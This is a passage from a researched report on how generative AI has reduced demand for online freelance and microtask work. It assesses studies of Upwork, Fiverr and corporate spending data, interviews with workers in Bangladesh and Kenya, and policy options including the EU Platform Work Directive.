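### Why the estimates differ

The table gives the main results for text and coding work, with the logarithmic results for posts and contract value converted to percentages.

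| Study | Months after ChatGPT | Compared with | Measure | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | 8 | Data entry, audio and video | Job posts | −21% |
| Liu and colleagues | 9 | Markets with low AI exposure | Job posts | −20% |
| Liu and colleagues | 9 | Markets with low AI exposure | Value of completed contracts | −27% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | About 9 | Work judged unaffected | Job posts | −24% |
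| Hui and colleagues | 5 | Freelancers in less affected occupations | Jobs started per freelancer | −2% as reported, perhaps −14% |
| Hui and colleagues | 5 | Freelancers in less affected occupations | Earnings per freelancer | −5.2% as reported |

The three teams found very similar results for job posts, although they defined affected work differently. Teutloff and colleagues counted most programming as complementary to AI, while the other two teams counted it as exposed to AI. The results might have differed more if all three had compared the same kinds of work.

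Jobs per freelancer can fall less than job posts because some freelancers leave. If 500 writers share 1,000 jobs, they get two each. If clients then post only 800 jobs and 100 writers leave, the remaining 400 still get two each, and a study of those 400 would find no effect. Hui and colleagues could see only profiles that were still active in April 2023, so their data excluded freelancers who had already closed their accounts.

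They also covered the shortest period after ChatGPT's release, and Brookings reports that the falls in jobs and earnings were still growing when the data ended. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the exposed markets alone, where posts dropped by about 10% at first and then by about another 5% each month. That analysis had no comparison group, so they couldn't separate the effect of ChatGPT from a general decline on the platform.

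A relative fall is also a poor guide to how freelancers experienced the change. On the growing platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied, a 24% relative fall meant about 11% fewer posts. On the shrinking platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, a 30% relative fall for writing meant about 39% fewer posts. A writer on the second platform would have found it much harder to get work, although ChatGPT's estimated effect there was only somewhat larger.

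### Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom

ChatGPT's effects are hard to measure because its release coincided with other changes that could have reduced demand for freelance work. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 4% by December, and technology companies that had expanded during the pandemic were cutting costs. A start-up short of money might postpone the same work that AI could do, such as marketing copy and website code.

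Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a downturn only if the downturn hits both groups equally. If higher interest rates had cut writing posts by 28% and video-editing posts by 10%, the calculation in the first example would still have given a 20% fall as the effect of ChatGPT. Some downturns do affect one kind of work more than another. Demirci and colleagues left blockchain and cryptocurrency work out of their study because a slump in that industry had reduced demand.

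Economists also disagree about AI's effect on ordinary jobs. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) describe the evidence as mixed and cite research in which the fall in entry-level hiring is attributed to broader economic forces rather than AI.

The timing suggests that interest rates were not the whole explanation. Rates had been rising for more than eight months before ChatGPT came out, yet demand for exposed and less exposed work moved roughly in parallel until then. Teutloff and colleagues also ran a placebo test with a pretend release date of 30 May 2022, after the first rate rises, and found no effect. This evidence is not conclusive, because companies can take many months to cut spending after rates go up.

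Hui and colleagues compared writers with themselves a year earlier, and Liu and colleagues ran a placebo test for 30 November 2021. Both checks make it unlikely that the falls were just the usual year-end slowdown. They don't rule out an effect from higher interest rates, because rates were still near zero in late 2021.

The detailed pattern of the falls is more convincing because it matches what early chatbots were good at. Higher interest rates are unlikely to explain why demand fell more for "about us" pages than for explainer video scripts, or more for Western European translation than for Arabic. Teutloff and colleagues warn that results for single clusters are less reliable than the average, since some clusters may already have been growing or shrinking before ChatGPT. Even so, the largest falls and rises are in the kinds of work where one would expect AI to matter.

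Demirci and colleagues offer similar evidence from Google searches. Job posts fell more in categories that people often searched for together with "ChatGPT", such as writing. An increase of one standard deviation in search interest was associated with 8% fewer posts. The searches don't show that clients had replaced freelancers, and with so few categories the link could partly be a coincidence.

Liu and colleagues got similar results when they added economic controls, but they acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate ChatGPT's effect from those of outside events. AI probably caused much of the fall in short writing and translation jobs. The evidence for an AI effect is weaker for coding, because technology companies were cutting back and Teutloff and colleagues found no significant fall in complementary work, which includes most programming. It is weakest for images, where the studies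 contradict each other.

Newer data could help separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began cutting in September 2024. If demand for writing then recovered relative to less exposed work, that would suggest interest rates mattered more than these studies indicate. If it kept falling, AI would be the more likely cause. Liu and colleagues say the market may have fallen sharply at first and then recovered as clients and freelancers adapted, but their data end in August 2023.

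### Early chatbots and whole projects

None of these studies has data from after September 2023. At the time, a client who wanted to replace a freelancer usually had to type a request into a chatbot, copy out the answer and fix it. The best available model for most of the period was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The results therefore don't measure how much work clients now give to far more capable models, or the effect of web agents, which almost nobody was using then.

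These studies also do not measure microtasks. Demirci and colleagues note that the platform they studied, unlike Mechanical Turk, also offers more complex jobs. A client who stops ordering blog posts from a freelancer is making a different decision from a requester who stops paying five people to label the same photo. Hui and colleagues also caution that their estimates may not apply to ordinary employment, because freelance jobs are short and separate from other duties, unlike most salaried work.

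Data entry is the closest thing to microtask work in these studies. Demirci and colleagues put it in their comparison group because they expected ChatGPT to affect it less, and Brookings also lists it among the services on which early AI tools would have little or no direct effect. Neither team could use the same comparison group today, because AI agents can now fill in spreadsheets and forms, and other models make video and audio. A new study that treated this work as unaffected would underestimate how much AI had reduced demand.

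## What do clients buy now that AI is cheap?

Clients spend less on Upwork and Fiverr, the two best-known freelance platforms, than they did a year ago, and a larger share of their spending goes to large projects. The two companies' accounts and three studies from 2026 cover the years since 2023, when the early studies of ChatGPT's effects ended.

### Fewer clients, larger projects

Upwork (2026) told investors that clients spent $914 million through the platform in the third quarter of 2026. Its earlier results imply an average of about $1.02 billion a quarter in the second half of 2025, so spending fell by roughly 10%. Spending had fallen by only 4% in the second quarter, according to Upwork's August results (Upwork, 2026). At its 2025 investor day, Upwork (2025) had forecast growth of 4% to 6% for 2026.

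Fiverr is shrinking faster. It lost about a quarter of its buyers in a year, according to Edgeman (2026) in *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*.

| | A year earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork: client spending, third quarter | About $1,020 million | $914 million | About −10% |
| Upwork: revenue, third quarter | $201.7 million | $186 million | −8% |
| Upwork: active clients, end of June | 796,000 | 763,000 | −4% |
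| Upwork: yearly spending per active client, September | $5,036 | $5,418 | +8% |
| Fiverr: active buyers, September | 3.3 million | 2.4 million | −26% |
| Fiverr: yearly spending per buyer, September | $330 | $373 | +13% |
| Fiverr: marketplace revenue, third quarter | $73.6 million | $55.4 million | −25% |

Both companies emphasise that spending per client is rising, but this average can rise without any client spending more. Suppose a platform has 90 clients who spend $100 a year and 10 who spend $1,000. The average is $190. If 30 of the small clients leave, the average rises to $229, although the platform's annual revenue falls by $3,000.

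There seems to be some growth in large projects. Upwork's contracts of $100,000 or more rose by 7% in a year. On Fiverr, projects worth at least $1,000 grew by around 15% in programming and in design, but projects of that size still make up only 16% of the value of completed projects.

Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said in August that "lower-complexity work continues to shift toward automation". Fiverr's finance chief attributed the loss of buyers mainly to a decline in small, simple jobs. When Fiverr lowered its forecast for the year in July, Globes blamed AI in its headline, *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026).

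Both companies also blame changes in internet search. People who once searched for "logo designer" and clicked on Fiverr may now ask an AI assistant and never see the site. Fiverr's chief executive told investors, "It is not a talent problem. It is a funnel problem." PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026) describes how the company is restructuring in response.

If that is right, freelancers are losing jobs on the platform because of AI even when AI does none of the work. Some of the clients who would have posted those jobs may still hire a person elsewhere. But executives have good reason to prefer this explanation, because they can fix their marketing more easily than they can stop clients from using AI.

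The growth in large contracts fits substitution by AI better than it fits trouble with search, which should reduce jobs of every size. But first-time buyers probably place many of the small orders, and they are also the most likely to arrive through a search engine. The companies could help settle this by publishing how many small jobs their long-standing clients order, since those clients already know where to find the site.

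### Following the money from freelancers to AI

Freelance platforms' accounts don't show what clients did with the money they stopped spending there. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, could see spending on both freelancers and AI because he works for Ramp, a US company that handles corporate cards and bill payments for other businesses. He picked firms that had bought freelance work online in each of the first two quarters of 2022, then tracked their payments to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and to OpenAI and Anthropic.

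Between the last quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to the two AI developers rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms spent nothing on the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2025.

AI's share of spending rose by 2.85 percentage points, more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell, so most of the new AI spending can't have come from money previously spent on freelancers. The firms were evidently buying AI for many other purposes, such as software development or customer service.

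Stevens used difference-in-differences to isolate substitution. He divided the firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, and compared the heavier users with the lightest. The heaviest users cut their marketplace spending the most and started buying AI earlier. For every dollar they withdrew from marketplaces, they spent about $0.03 more on AI. The next group spent $0.30 more per dollar withdrawn, though this result was statistically significant only in the final quarter.

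If AI did all the work that the freelancers used to do, it would be about 33 times cheaper at $0.03 per dollar and 3.3 times cheaper at $0.30. Stevens thinks the true figure is somewhere between those of the two groups. Yet he summarises the result for the heaviest users as a "20 to 25x" saving, which would mean $0.04 to $0.05 per dollar.

His other figures don't quite match either. The heaviest users' AI share rose by 0.8 percentage points and their marketplace share fell by 15 points. If both changes refer to the same quarter, that is about $0.05 of added AI spending for each dollar cut from marketplaces, or 19 times cheaper. Rounding can't explain the gap between 19 and 33.

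### Why "25 times cheaper" is unreliable

Comparing the rise in AI spending with the fall in freelance spending shows how cheap AI is only if AI replaced all the lost freelance work. Suppose a firm spends $100 less on freelancers and $3 more on AI. If it also hired a designer who took over $90 worth of the freelancers' work, AI replaced only the other $10 and is about three times cheaper at that work, not 33 times. A very low ratio of AI spending to lost freelance spending could therefore mean that AI is extremely cheap, or that it replaced little of the work.

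Stevens also leaves out much of what firms spend on AI, which makes it look cheaper than it is. He doesn't count Google, Microsoft or Meta, because he couldn't separate their AI products from everything else they sell. He also excludes AI features inside design or office software, and the time employees spend writing prompts and checking results, which could easily cost more than the AI itself.

It isn't clear who the heaviest users were. Stevens describes them both as the top quarter of firms and as firms that spent at least 75% of their money on marketplaces. The first is much more plausible, since few businesses could spend three-quarters of their money on freelancers. If he meant the second, these firms would still have spent about 60% or more of their money on freelancers after a 15-point fall, so they would hardly have replaced them.

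Stevens also ranked the firms by their spending in a single quarter. A firm that was paying freelancers to build a website that spring would have ranked high and then spent much less once the site was finished, with or without AI. He acknowledges that the heaviest users had spent significantly more in late 2021 than in early 2022. Their spending may have been falling before ChatGPT came out, although the later drop was much larger and lasted.

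The biggest gap is the lack of a baseline for how many firms would have stopped using freelancers anyway. Every firm in the sample was using them in early 2022, so the number could only stay the same or fall. If 21% of the remaining firms stopped each year for ordinary reasons, just over half would have stopped after three years. Firms that started using freelancers after 2022 could have replaced the ones that stopped, but the sample excludes them.

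Spending on marketplaces collapsed among Ramp's customers, but Upwork's accounts suggest that the whole market had not collapsed by the third quarter of 2025. In that quarter, the Ramp customers in the study gave marketplaces just 0.14% of their spending, while Upwork (2025) reported that its client spending had grown by 2% in a year.

Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, a summary by the company's lead economist, makes stronger claims than the study. It says that more than half of the businesses "have stopped entirely", but a firm that spent nothing in one quarter may have hired a freelancer in the next. It also predicts that AI will create more roles than it destroys, which the payment data can't show.

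The study still makes substitution a more likely explanation, because the firms with the most freelance work to replace moved to AI first. Ramp could test this further by looking at firms that had bought no AI by 2025. If half of those had also stopped using freelancers, AI would explain little of the fall. The comparison would still be very useful, though imperfect, because some of those firms would be using Google's or Microsoft's AI.

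### Do clients still pay for skill?

Clients who keep hiring may care less about experience if AI helps weaker freelancers catch up, as Hui and colleagues suggested. Siddiq and Zhang tested this in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026), using records of 49,610 Upwork freelancers who started at least one contract in 2022. They completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

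Siddiq and Zhang measured each line of work's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that a language model could speed up by at least half. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. After ChatGPT's release, contracts per freelancer in the most exposed work fell by about 7% relative to work with no exposure. The gap widened to 9.6% in the year to March 2026, even though the Federal Reserve had started cutting interest rates, so AI is a more likely cause than high rates.

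The headline result is about what predicts hiring. In the most exposed work, the combined importance of a freelancer's self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8%, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. Siddiq and Zhang calculated this in four steps:

1. They converted the text of each profile, including job titles, degrees and clients' comments, into lists of numbers that capture its meaning.
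2. For each quarter, they built a statistical model that predicted a freelancer's number of contracts from four blocks of information: self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate.
3. They refitted the model with every possible combination of blocks and measured how much each block changed the prediction on average. This average is called a Shapley value.
4. They compared how each block's contribution changed after ChatGPT in more and less exposed work.

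A simplified case has only two blocks, reputation and price. The average freelancer gets two contracts. Knowing a translator's reputation alone raises the prediction to four, her price alone raises it to three, and both together raise it to six. Reputation adds two contracts if it comes first and three if it comes second, so its average contribution is 2.5. Price adds one if it comes first and two if it comes second, so its average contribution is 1.5. Together they account for the four contracts above the average.

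The 7.8% fall is weaker evidence about skill than it sounds, because a profile also shows what kind of work someone does. When demand for translation falls, the word "translator" predicts fewer contracts in the model. The contributions of a translator's job title, language degree and past translation jobs all shrink, even if clients value a good translator as much as before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the changes in the four contributions have to add up to about the fall in demand. A fall of 7.8% and a rise of 1.1% roughly add up to the 7% fall in contracts.

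The rise in price's apparent contribution is ambiguous too. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with higher rates got more work, so a low rate may have counted against people in badly paid fields. If clients then gave less weight to rates, that penalty would shrink and price would appear to contribute more. The price figures had also changed slightly before ChatGPT's release.

Siddiq and Zhang's second test is more convincing because it compares stronger and weaker freelancers directly. They split the sample in half by the demand each person's profile predicted before ChatGPT. The top half's lead over the bottom half narrowed by 6.2% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by 10.3% more in the final year. Demand also shifted from expensive to cheap freelancers, but this shift was statistically significant only in the final year, when it was 7.9%.

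Even this narrowing could partly come from the measure used, the logarithm of contracts plus one, which makes the same percentage loss look bigger for busier people. If one translator goes from ten contracts to five and another from two to one, both have lost half their work. But on this scale the first has lost 0.61 and the second 0.41, so the gap between them seems to have narrowed. The freelancers in the top half were busier to begin with, and exposed work lost the most contracts, so some narrowing would appear even if clients treated everyone alike.

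Closed accounts are another problem, as they were for Hui and colleagues. Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles in March 2026, so they couldn't see anyone who had left Upwork by then. The people who had lost the most work were probably the most likely to leave.

The study therefore probably underestimates how much work people in exposed fields lost. It could also exaggerate the decline in the value of skill, if struggling beginners are more likely than struggling veterans to close their accounts. Upwork could check this using its records of closed accounts.

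Hui and colleagues also found that a good track record gave freelancers no clear protection in the first months after ChatGPT's release, though their study has some of the same measurement problems. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that experience has lost value in fields such as translation, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much.

### What people ask ChatGPT to do and what they hire for

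Writing makes up a large share of what people ask ChatGPT to do, but very little of what clients post on Upwork. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's work categories and compared them with job posts. Three of the six researchers work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. Both companies benefit if readers conclude that AI is useful and that businesses still need freelancers.

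For 63 categories of work, Chin and colleagues compared each category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 with its share of Upwork posts in early 2023, then checked whether its share of posts had risen or fallen by late 2025. The results fit substitution in 43 categories, where the share of posts fell if people used ChatGPT for the work relatively often and rose if they used it relatively little.

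Random variation in the data would tend to hide this pattern. A category with unusually few posts in early 2023 would appear both heavy in ChatGPT use and fast-growing, the opposite of what substitution would produce. The true link may therefore be somewhat stronger than the measured one.

The table shows some of the changes in the year to the first half of 2026. The last column is the change relative to each category's earlier share.

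| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, early 2025 | Share of Upwork posts, early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile development | 0.18% | 5.54% | 7.81% | +41% |
| Video and animation | 1.02% | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
| Customer service and tech support | 6.52% | 1.12% | 1.23% | +10% |
| Virtual assistance | 0.28% | 3.39% | 3.20% | −6% |
| Data entry and transcription | 0.37% | 1.39% | 1.09% | −22% |
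| Content writing | 14.45% | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Data extraction | 0.08% | 0.66% | 0.37% | −44% |

Data entry is the closest of these categories to microtasks. The early studies treated it as work that AI would hardly affect, so its decline suggests that AI now affects more kinds of work. But people rarely use ChatGPT for data entry. Businesses may automate it with other software or with agents, which a sample of ChatGPT conversations would miss. The sample would also miss programming done with separate coding tools, which many developers use.

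Customer service, by contrast, gained share on Upwork even though people use ChatGPT for it a lot. Chin and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is no simple pattern of substitution, though their results point towards substitution in about two-thirds of categories. They couldn't match the two datasets, so they don't know whether any particular client stopped posting jobs after starting to use ChatGPT.

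All these figures are shares, so one category can gain just because others shrink. Chin and colleagues mention that content writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025, so the total fell too, but they don't say by how much. If it fell by 25%, a category whose share grew by a third would have had exactly as many posts as before. Video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to the marketplace, so their number may not have risen.

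### Bigger budgets for AI projects

Some clients hire freelancers because of AI. They might want someone to connect a chatbot to their customer records, make an advert with a video generator or fix AI-written text. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets for such projects were 52% higher than for other projects in the same category and month.

Clients mostly bought more work rather than paying a higher price for it, so the 52% figure doesn't mean that freelancers earn that much more for the same work. On hourly jobs, clients offered only about 1.5% more per hour for AI-related work, but freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The fixed-price figures are the budgets clients posted, which may differ from what they paid.

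The figures also don't show that adding AI makes a given project bigger. Businesses with more money may be more likely to start AI projects. AI-related posts have only slightly more distinct tasks than other posts (3.35 versus 3.19 per post), so the extra hours must come mostly from larger or harder tasks.

Upwork's Future Workforce Index, a marketing publication, reports that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't (Upwork, 2026). The 1.5% gap within categories suggests that most of this premium comes from the kind of work they do. A machine learning engineer would earn more than a typist even if neither used AI. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the 34% covers what freelancers earned and the 1.5% covers what clients offered.

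Simple AI work is already getting cheaper. In the same index, the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings from these contracts would have grown by about 65%. In AI-assisted professional services, such as accounting or law, the number of contracts rose by 72% and earnings rose too.

In August, Upwork launched a connection that lets AI agents draft job posts and search for freelancers. Upwork said that client spending through this connection grew by more than 150% from September to October, but didn't say how much they spent. Growth that fast two months after a launch usually means spending started low.

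For now, the growth in AI work on Upwork is much too small to make up for the decline in other work. Clients spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills in the third quarter of 2026, about $40 million more than a year earlier. Spending on other freelancers fell by roughly $145 million, or 15%.

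## What happens to the workers?

Freelancers who lose work on one platform may find clients elsewhere, change fields or take an ordinary job, so a fall in spending on freelancers doesn't show how much worse off they are. No one appears to have measured the same workers' total income before and after AI took over some of their tasks. Most of the evidence is about how freelancers change their behaviour on a platform and what they tell interviewers.

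### Changing fields and chasing bigger jobs

*Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2024) examined how freelancers on Upwork changed the way they bid for jobs after ChatGPT's release. The data covered 312,143 freelancers, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. Freelancers already established on the platform sent 51% to 62% fewer bids, and the drop lasted nearly a year.

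Total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady, so the freelancers didn't necessarily lose half their work. Some may have won as many jobs as before by bidding more selectively. But newcomers were also joining in large numbers and may have taken some of that work.

The published version of the study, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, finds that freelancers whose work was more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and towards higher-value contracts. An earlier version found that established freelancers who faced more competition aimed for lower-value jobs. Both findings could be true, because the earlier version grouped freelancers by changes in demand and competition, and the later one by AI exposure and skill. But it is too early to conclude that displaced freelancers generally move to better work.

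Bids also show the work freelancers hope to get, which may differ from the work they win. Suppose a copywriter bids on eight small jobs and two large ones each month. If half the small jobs disappear and she bids on only four, while still bidding on two large ones, large jobs rise from 20% to 33% of her bids, although she is no more likely to win one.

Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to cut back on bidding, change fields or move upmarket. The researchers suggest that these freelancers have more to lose by moving. For example, a legal translator with hundreds of good reviews would start again with none as a web designer. In a 2024 presentation, Yiu and colleagues reported that skilled and experienced freelancers were more likely to embrace AI within their existing field.

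The cost of moving is a more plausible reason these freelancers stayed than having loyal clients and less need to move, because Hui and colleagues found that a good track record gave no clear protection against losing work. Freelancers who do move can also make things harder for people already in the new field, as Liu and colleagues found in programming.

### Falling prices in Bangladesh

Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Twenty-one used AI in their own work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Eleven of the 16 thought it threatened other people, such as beginners or those in another line of work.

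Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each of them uses AI to keep up, but their competitors and clients have the same tools, so the price of the work falls. For example, a designer might charge $20 for a logo that takes four hours. If AI cuts the time to one hour and the price stays the same, her hourly pay rises from $5 to $20. If the price falls to $5, she still earns $5 an hour, but she needs four times as many orders to make the same income.

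One freelancer said there used to be an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, but people now charge as little as $1. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. Another said clients justified offering her less by saying, "I can do this with AI, too". AI can therefore lower a freelancer's pay even if the client never uses it.

The interviews can't show how common this is. Only three people directly described pressure on prices, and nobody said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Most of the 30 were students, and Hasan found them through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups. They needed an active profile on a platform, so the study left out anyone who had already given up. AI users were more likely than non-users to say that AI was replacing work (13 of 21, compared with 3 of 9), but with so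 few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A forecast and a survey in Kenya

*AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) compared a forecast of AI's effects with the views of freelancers in Nairobi. Latif divided four kinds of work into tasks and had GPT-4 score features of each task, such as how much context it requires. Latif then adjusted the scores by hand and combined them into a measure of how much AI threatens people's livelihoods.

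| Work | Predicted threat, from −1 to 1 | Freelancers' worry about AI, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.05 | 2.44 |
| Virtual assistance | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| Transcription | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| Web and software development | 0.37 | 2.00 |

Writers faced the smallest predicted threat but worried the most. The studies of job posts suggest they were right to worry, since demand for writing fell more than demand for most other work.

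The forecast probably went wrong partly because it treats time saved on unpaid tasks, such as writing proposals, as compensation for losing paid ones. About 35% of a freelance writer's work is unpaid in Latif's model, so this assumption greatly lowers the predicted threat. But writing proposals faster doesn't help much when there are fewer jobs to apply for and every rival can do the same.

Latif suggests that the average score of 0.21 might correspond to losing about a fifth of the work, and compares this with a reported 24% fall in jobs. But the score isn't a percentage of jobs, so the similarity means little.

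The survey reached only 52 freelancers in the first half of 2024, before capable web agents were widely available, and the worry scores come from only 41 of them. Freelancers who had more control over their work and were happier with their finances felt more confident about finding work over the next six months. Years of experience made no clear difference.

Two of Latif's interviews show why control might matter. Jasper, who runs a small firm, said his team used to build three websites a month and could now build three a week. Iris became a virtual assistant because her three-month maternity leave was too short to care for a baby with health complications. She worried about what she would do if AI took the online work. If there are enough clients, Jasper can take more orders when AI makes the work faster, while Iris has few alternatives if her clients leave.

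### Does relying on AI erode freelancers' skills?

Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that AI could leave freelancers with weaker skills as well as less work. Clients ask a model for a first draft, then pay a freelancer less than before to correct it. A writer who spends the day correcting a chatbot's mistakes gets less practice at writing. When models no longer need correcting, that writer loses the correction work too, and hasn't kept up their writing skills.

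There is little evidence for this. Rajpal's workshop paper relies on earlier studies and on interviews that are not yet published. The best precedent is translation, where correcting machine output became a common job, usually at lower rates than translating from scratch. That supports the claim about pay, but it doesn't show that translators became worse at translating. To test that, researchers would have to give the same freelancers similar tasks without AI every year or so.

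Some correction work may demand more skill than the original job. A developer in Hasan's study said that clients build 60% to 70% of a program with AI, get stuck and need someone fairly senior to finish it. That would keep senior developers in practice, but beginners would lose the simple jobs they used to learn on. This fits Teutloff and colleagues' finding of weaker growth in posts for novices where AI could help. The evidence is therefore stronger for a risk to beginners than for the claim that everyone's skills are eroding.

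### Two Mechanical Turk workers

Changing fields was never easy for some Mechanical Turk workers. Krystal Kauffman started on the platform in 2015, when a serious illness meant she had to work from home and few employers offered remote jobs. It became her full-time work. Kauffman responds to the argument that workers chose to accept low pay by saying that she "had no meaningful choice". She writes that the platform also attracted carers, single parents and disabled people who had trouble getting ordinary jobs.

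Krista Pawloski also came to work there full time. She wrote for In These Times that she began by tagging photos for extra money while on maternity leave. When Amazon suspended her account, she told 404 Media that the platform was her largest source of income. She couldn't see how much money was still in the account, but thought it was $200 or less.

Both women became organisers with Turkopticon, and neither is a typical user of the platform. Moss and colleagues' figures suggest that only one in five of its American workers used their earnings for essential expenses in 2019, but that was still about 20,000 people. The number was probably much lower by the time Amazon closed the platform.

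Nobody seems to have counted how many of the remaining workers found other income. Pawloski says dozens contacted her when they heard about the closure. Better-paid data work increasingly goes to people with professional experience, so former Mechanical Turk workers may not qualify for it.

Kauffman criticises the lack of a US federal law protecting data workers and wants readers to raise the issue with their representatives. In an earlier article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she and Adrienne Williams called for collective bargaining across whole industries, tax incentives for companies that refuse to replace workers with AI, and serious consideration of a universal basic income. Pawloski says Turkopticon has helped more than 1,000 workers overturn mistaken suspensions over the past few years.

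### Why official statistics miss these losses

Unemployment figures can stay low while crowd workers lose most of their income. Under the usual international definition, anyone who does at least one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed, including a worker whose hours have fallen from 30 a week to three. Layoff figures don't include these losses either, because they count employees who are dismissed, not freelancers whose clients stop posting jobs.

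The work also crosses borders. If a company in Ohio replaces a transcriber in Nairobi with AI, no American loses a job, and a Kenyan survey may record only a self-employed person who earns less than before. Researchers often have to piece together evidence from other sources. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), for example, combines web traffic analysis with interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela.

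Online freelancing is only a small part of the labour market, as the review *AI and jobs* points out, so even a large loss of work on the platforms could be too small to see in national employment figures. Stable figures are therefore very weak evidence that crowd workers are all right.

Tax records could provide much better evidence. A tax authority could find people who reported income from Mechanical Turk in 2025 and compare their total income that year with 2027. The comparison would miss people who didn't report their earnings, and each tax authority could include only its own taxpayers. But it would show whether people had replaced any income they lost, including those who had left platform work.

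### Notice, pay and portable records

Lawmakers could require platforms to give workers several months' notice before closing, which would have helped when Mechanical Turk closed. US law generally requires large employers to give employees 60 days' warning of a mass layoff, but the platform's workers were independent contractors and had only about five weeks. A notice rule wouldn't help when a platform stays open and the tasks gradually disappear, because no single requester is responsible for a worker's whole income.

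Minimum pay rules could give companies another reason to switch to AI, but for many labelling tasks the price gap is already too large for this to matter. When a person's label costs dozens of times as much as a model's, raising the human price by half would hardly affect a requester who is satisfied with the model's labels. Pay rules would help workers most where requesters need human answers, as in surveys, provided requesters couldn't easily hire people in countries without such rules.

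Portable records would let workers take proof of their past work to a new platform. Latif argues that good reviews help freelancers attract a steady supply of clients, so losing those reviews can hurt their business. But a record is useful only if other platforms trust it, and Mechanical Turk's approval rates had stopped being a good guide to quality. The rates could also be unfairly low. Kauffman and Williams describe a requester that posted more than 70,000 tasks in 2022 and damaged workers' ratings by rejecting their answers en masse without explanation.

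A portable record would therefore need a way to correct mistakes. Portable records also can't create more work. If ten translators apply for five jobs, better records may change who is hired, but five translators will still miss out.

### Income support and training

Income support would help people even if nobody could prove that AI had taken their work. That is a major advantage, because the closure of Mechanical Turk shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of AI from those of bad management and competition. A scheme only for people displaced by AI would probably exclude many workers who couldn't show why their tasks had stopped.

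General support costs more because it also covers people who lost income for other reasons. It would also have to account for irregular earnings, since a freelancer might make $800 one month and nothing the next. Kauffman and Williams want any basic income to come on top of existing social programmes, which adds to the cost.

Manav Raj, one of Yiu's co-authors, told Knowledge at Wharton that governments should help people move to other work. Rajpal wants platforms to provide training and to pay fairly for correcting AI output. But training is risky for workers if AI may soon be able to do the new job too. It is also hardest for those who most need the money to take unpaid time off to learn.

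### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union has gone further than most governments in regulating platforms. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, required member states to put new protections into national law by 2 December 2026. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million, but that includes drivers and couriers as well as people who work online.

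The directive can cover microtask workers in the EU. It applies to online as well as on-location work, wherever the platform is based. But being covered doesn't automatically make someone an employee.

Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains that if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Direction and control could be hard to establish on a site like Mechanical Turk, where workers chose their own tasks and hours, and requesters set the pay and judged the answers. The platform could argue that it only brought the two sides together. A data vendor that assigns tasks and tracks workers' time would have a weaker case. National laws and courts will have to settle how much control triggers the presumption.

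Other parts of the directive also protect self-employed people. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers gain rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions. Someone in the EU whose account an algorithm suspended could demand an explanation, which Mechanical Turk workers often struggled to get. These rights probably wouldn't help if a human requester unfairly rejected an answer, and the directive doesn't oblige clients to keep buying human work.

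All but four EU member states missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026), which also reports that unions fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had acted by 1 December. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists alongside them. Poland missed the deadline, according to *Minął unijny termin* (Interia, 2026). A month before the deadline, *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reported that the upper house of Germany's parliament had recently had to ask the government for a draft law.

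The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into law. Even with full compliance, the directive wouldn't cover most of the workers described here. A Kenyan freelancer who transcribes recordings for a German client does the work in Kenya, so the directive doesn't apply.
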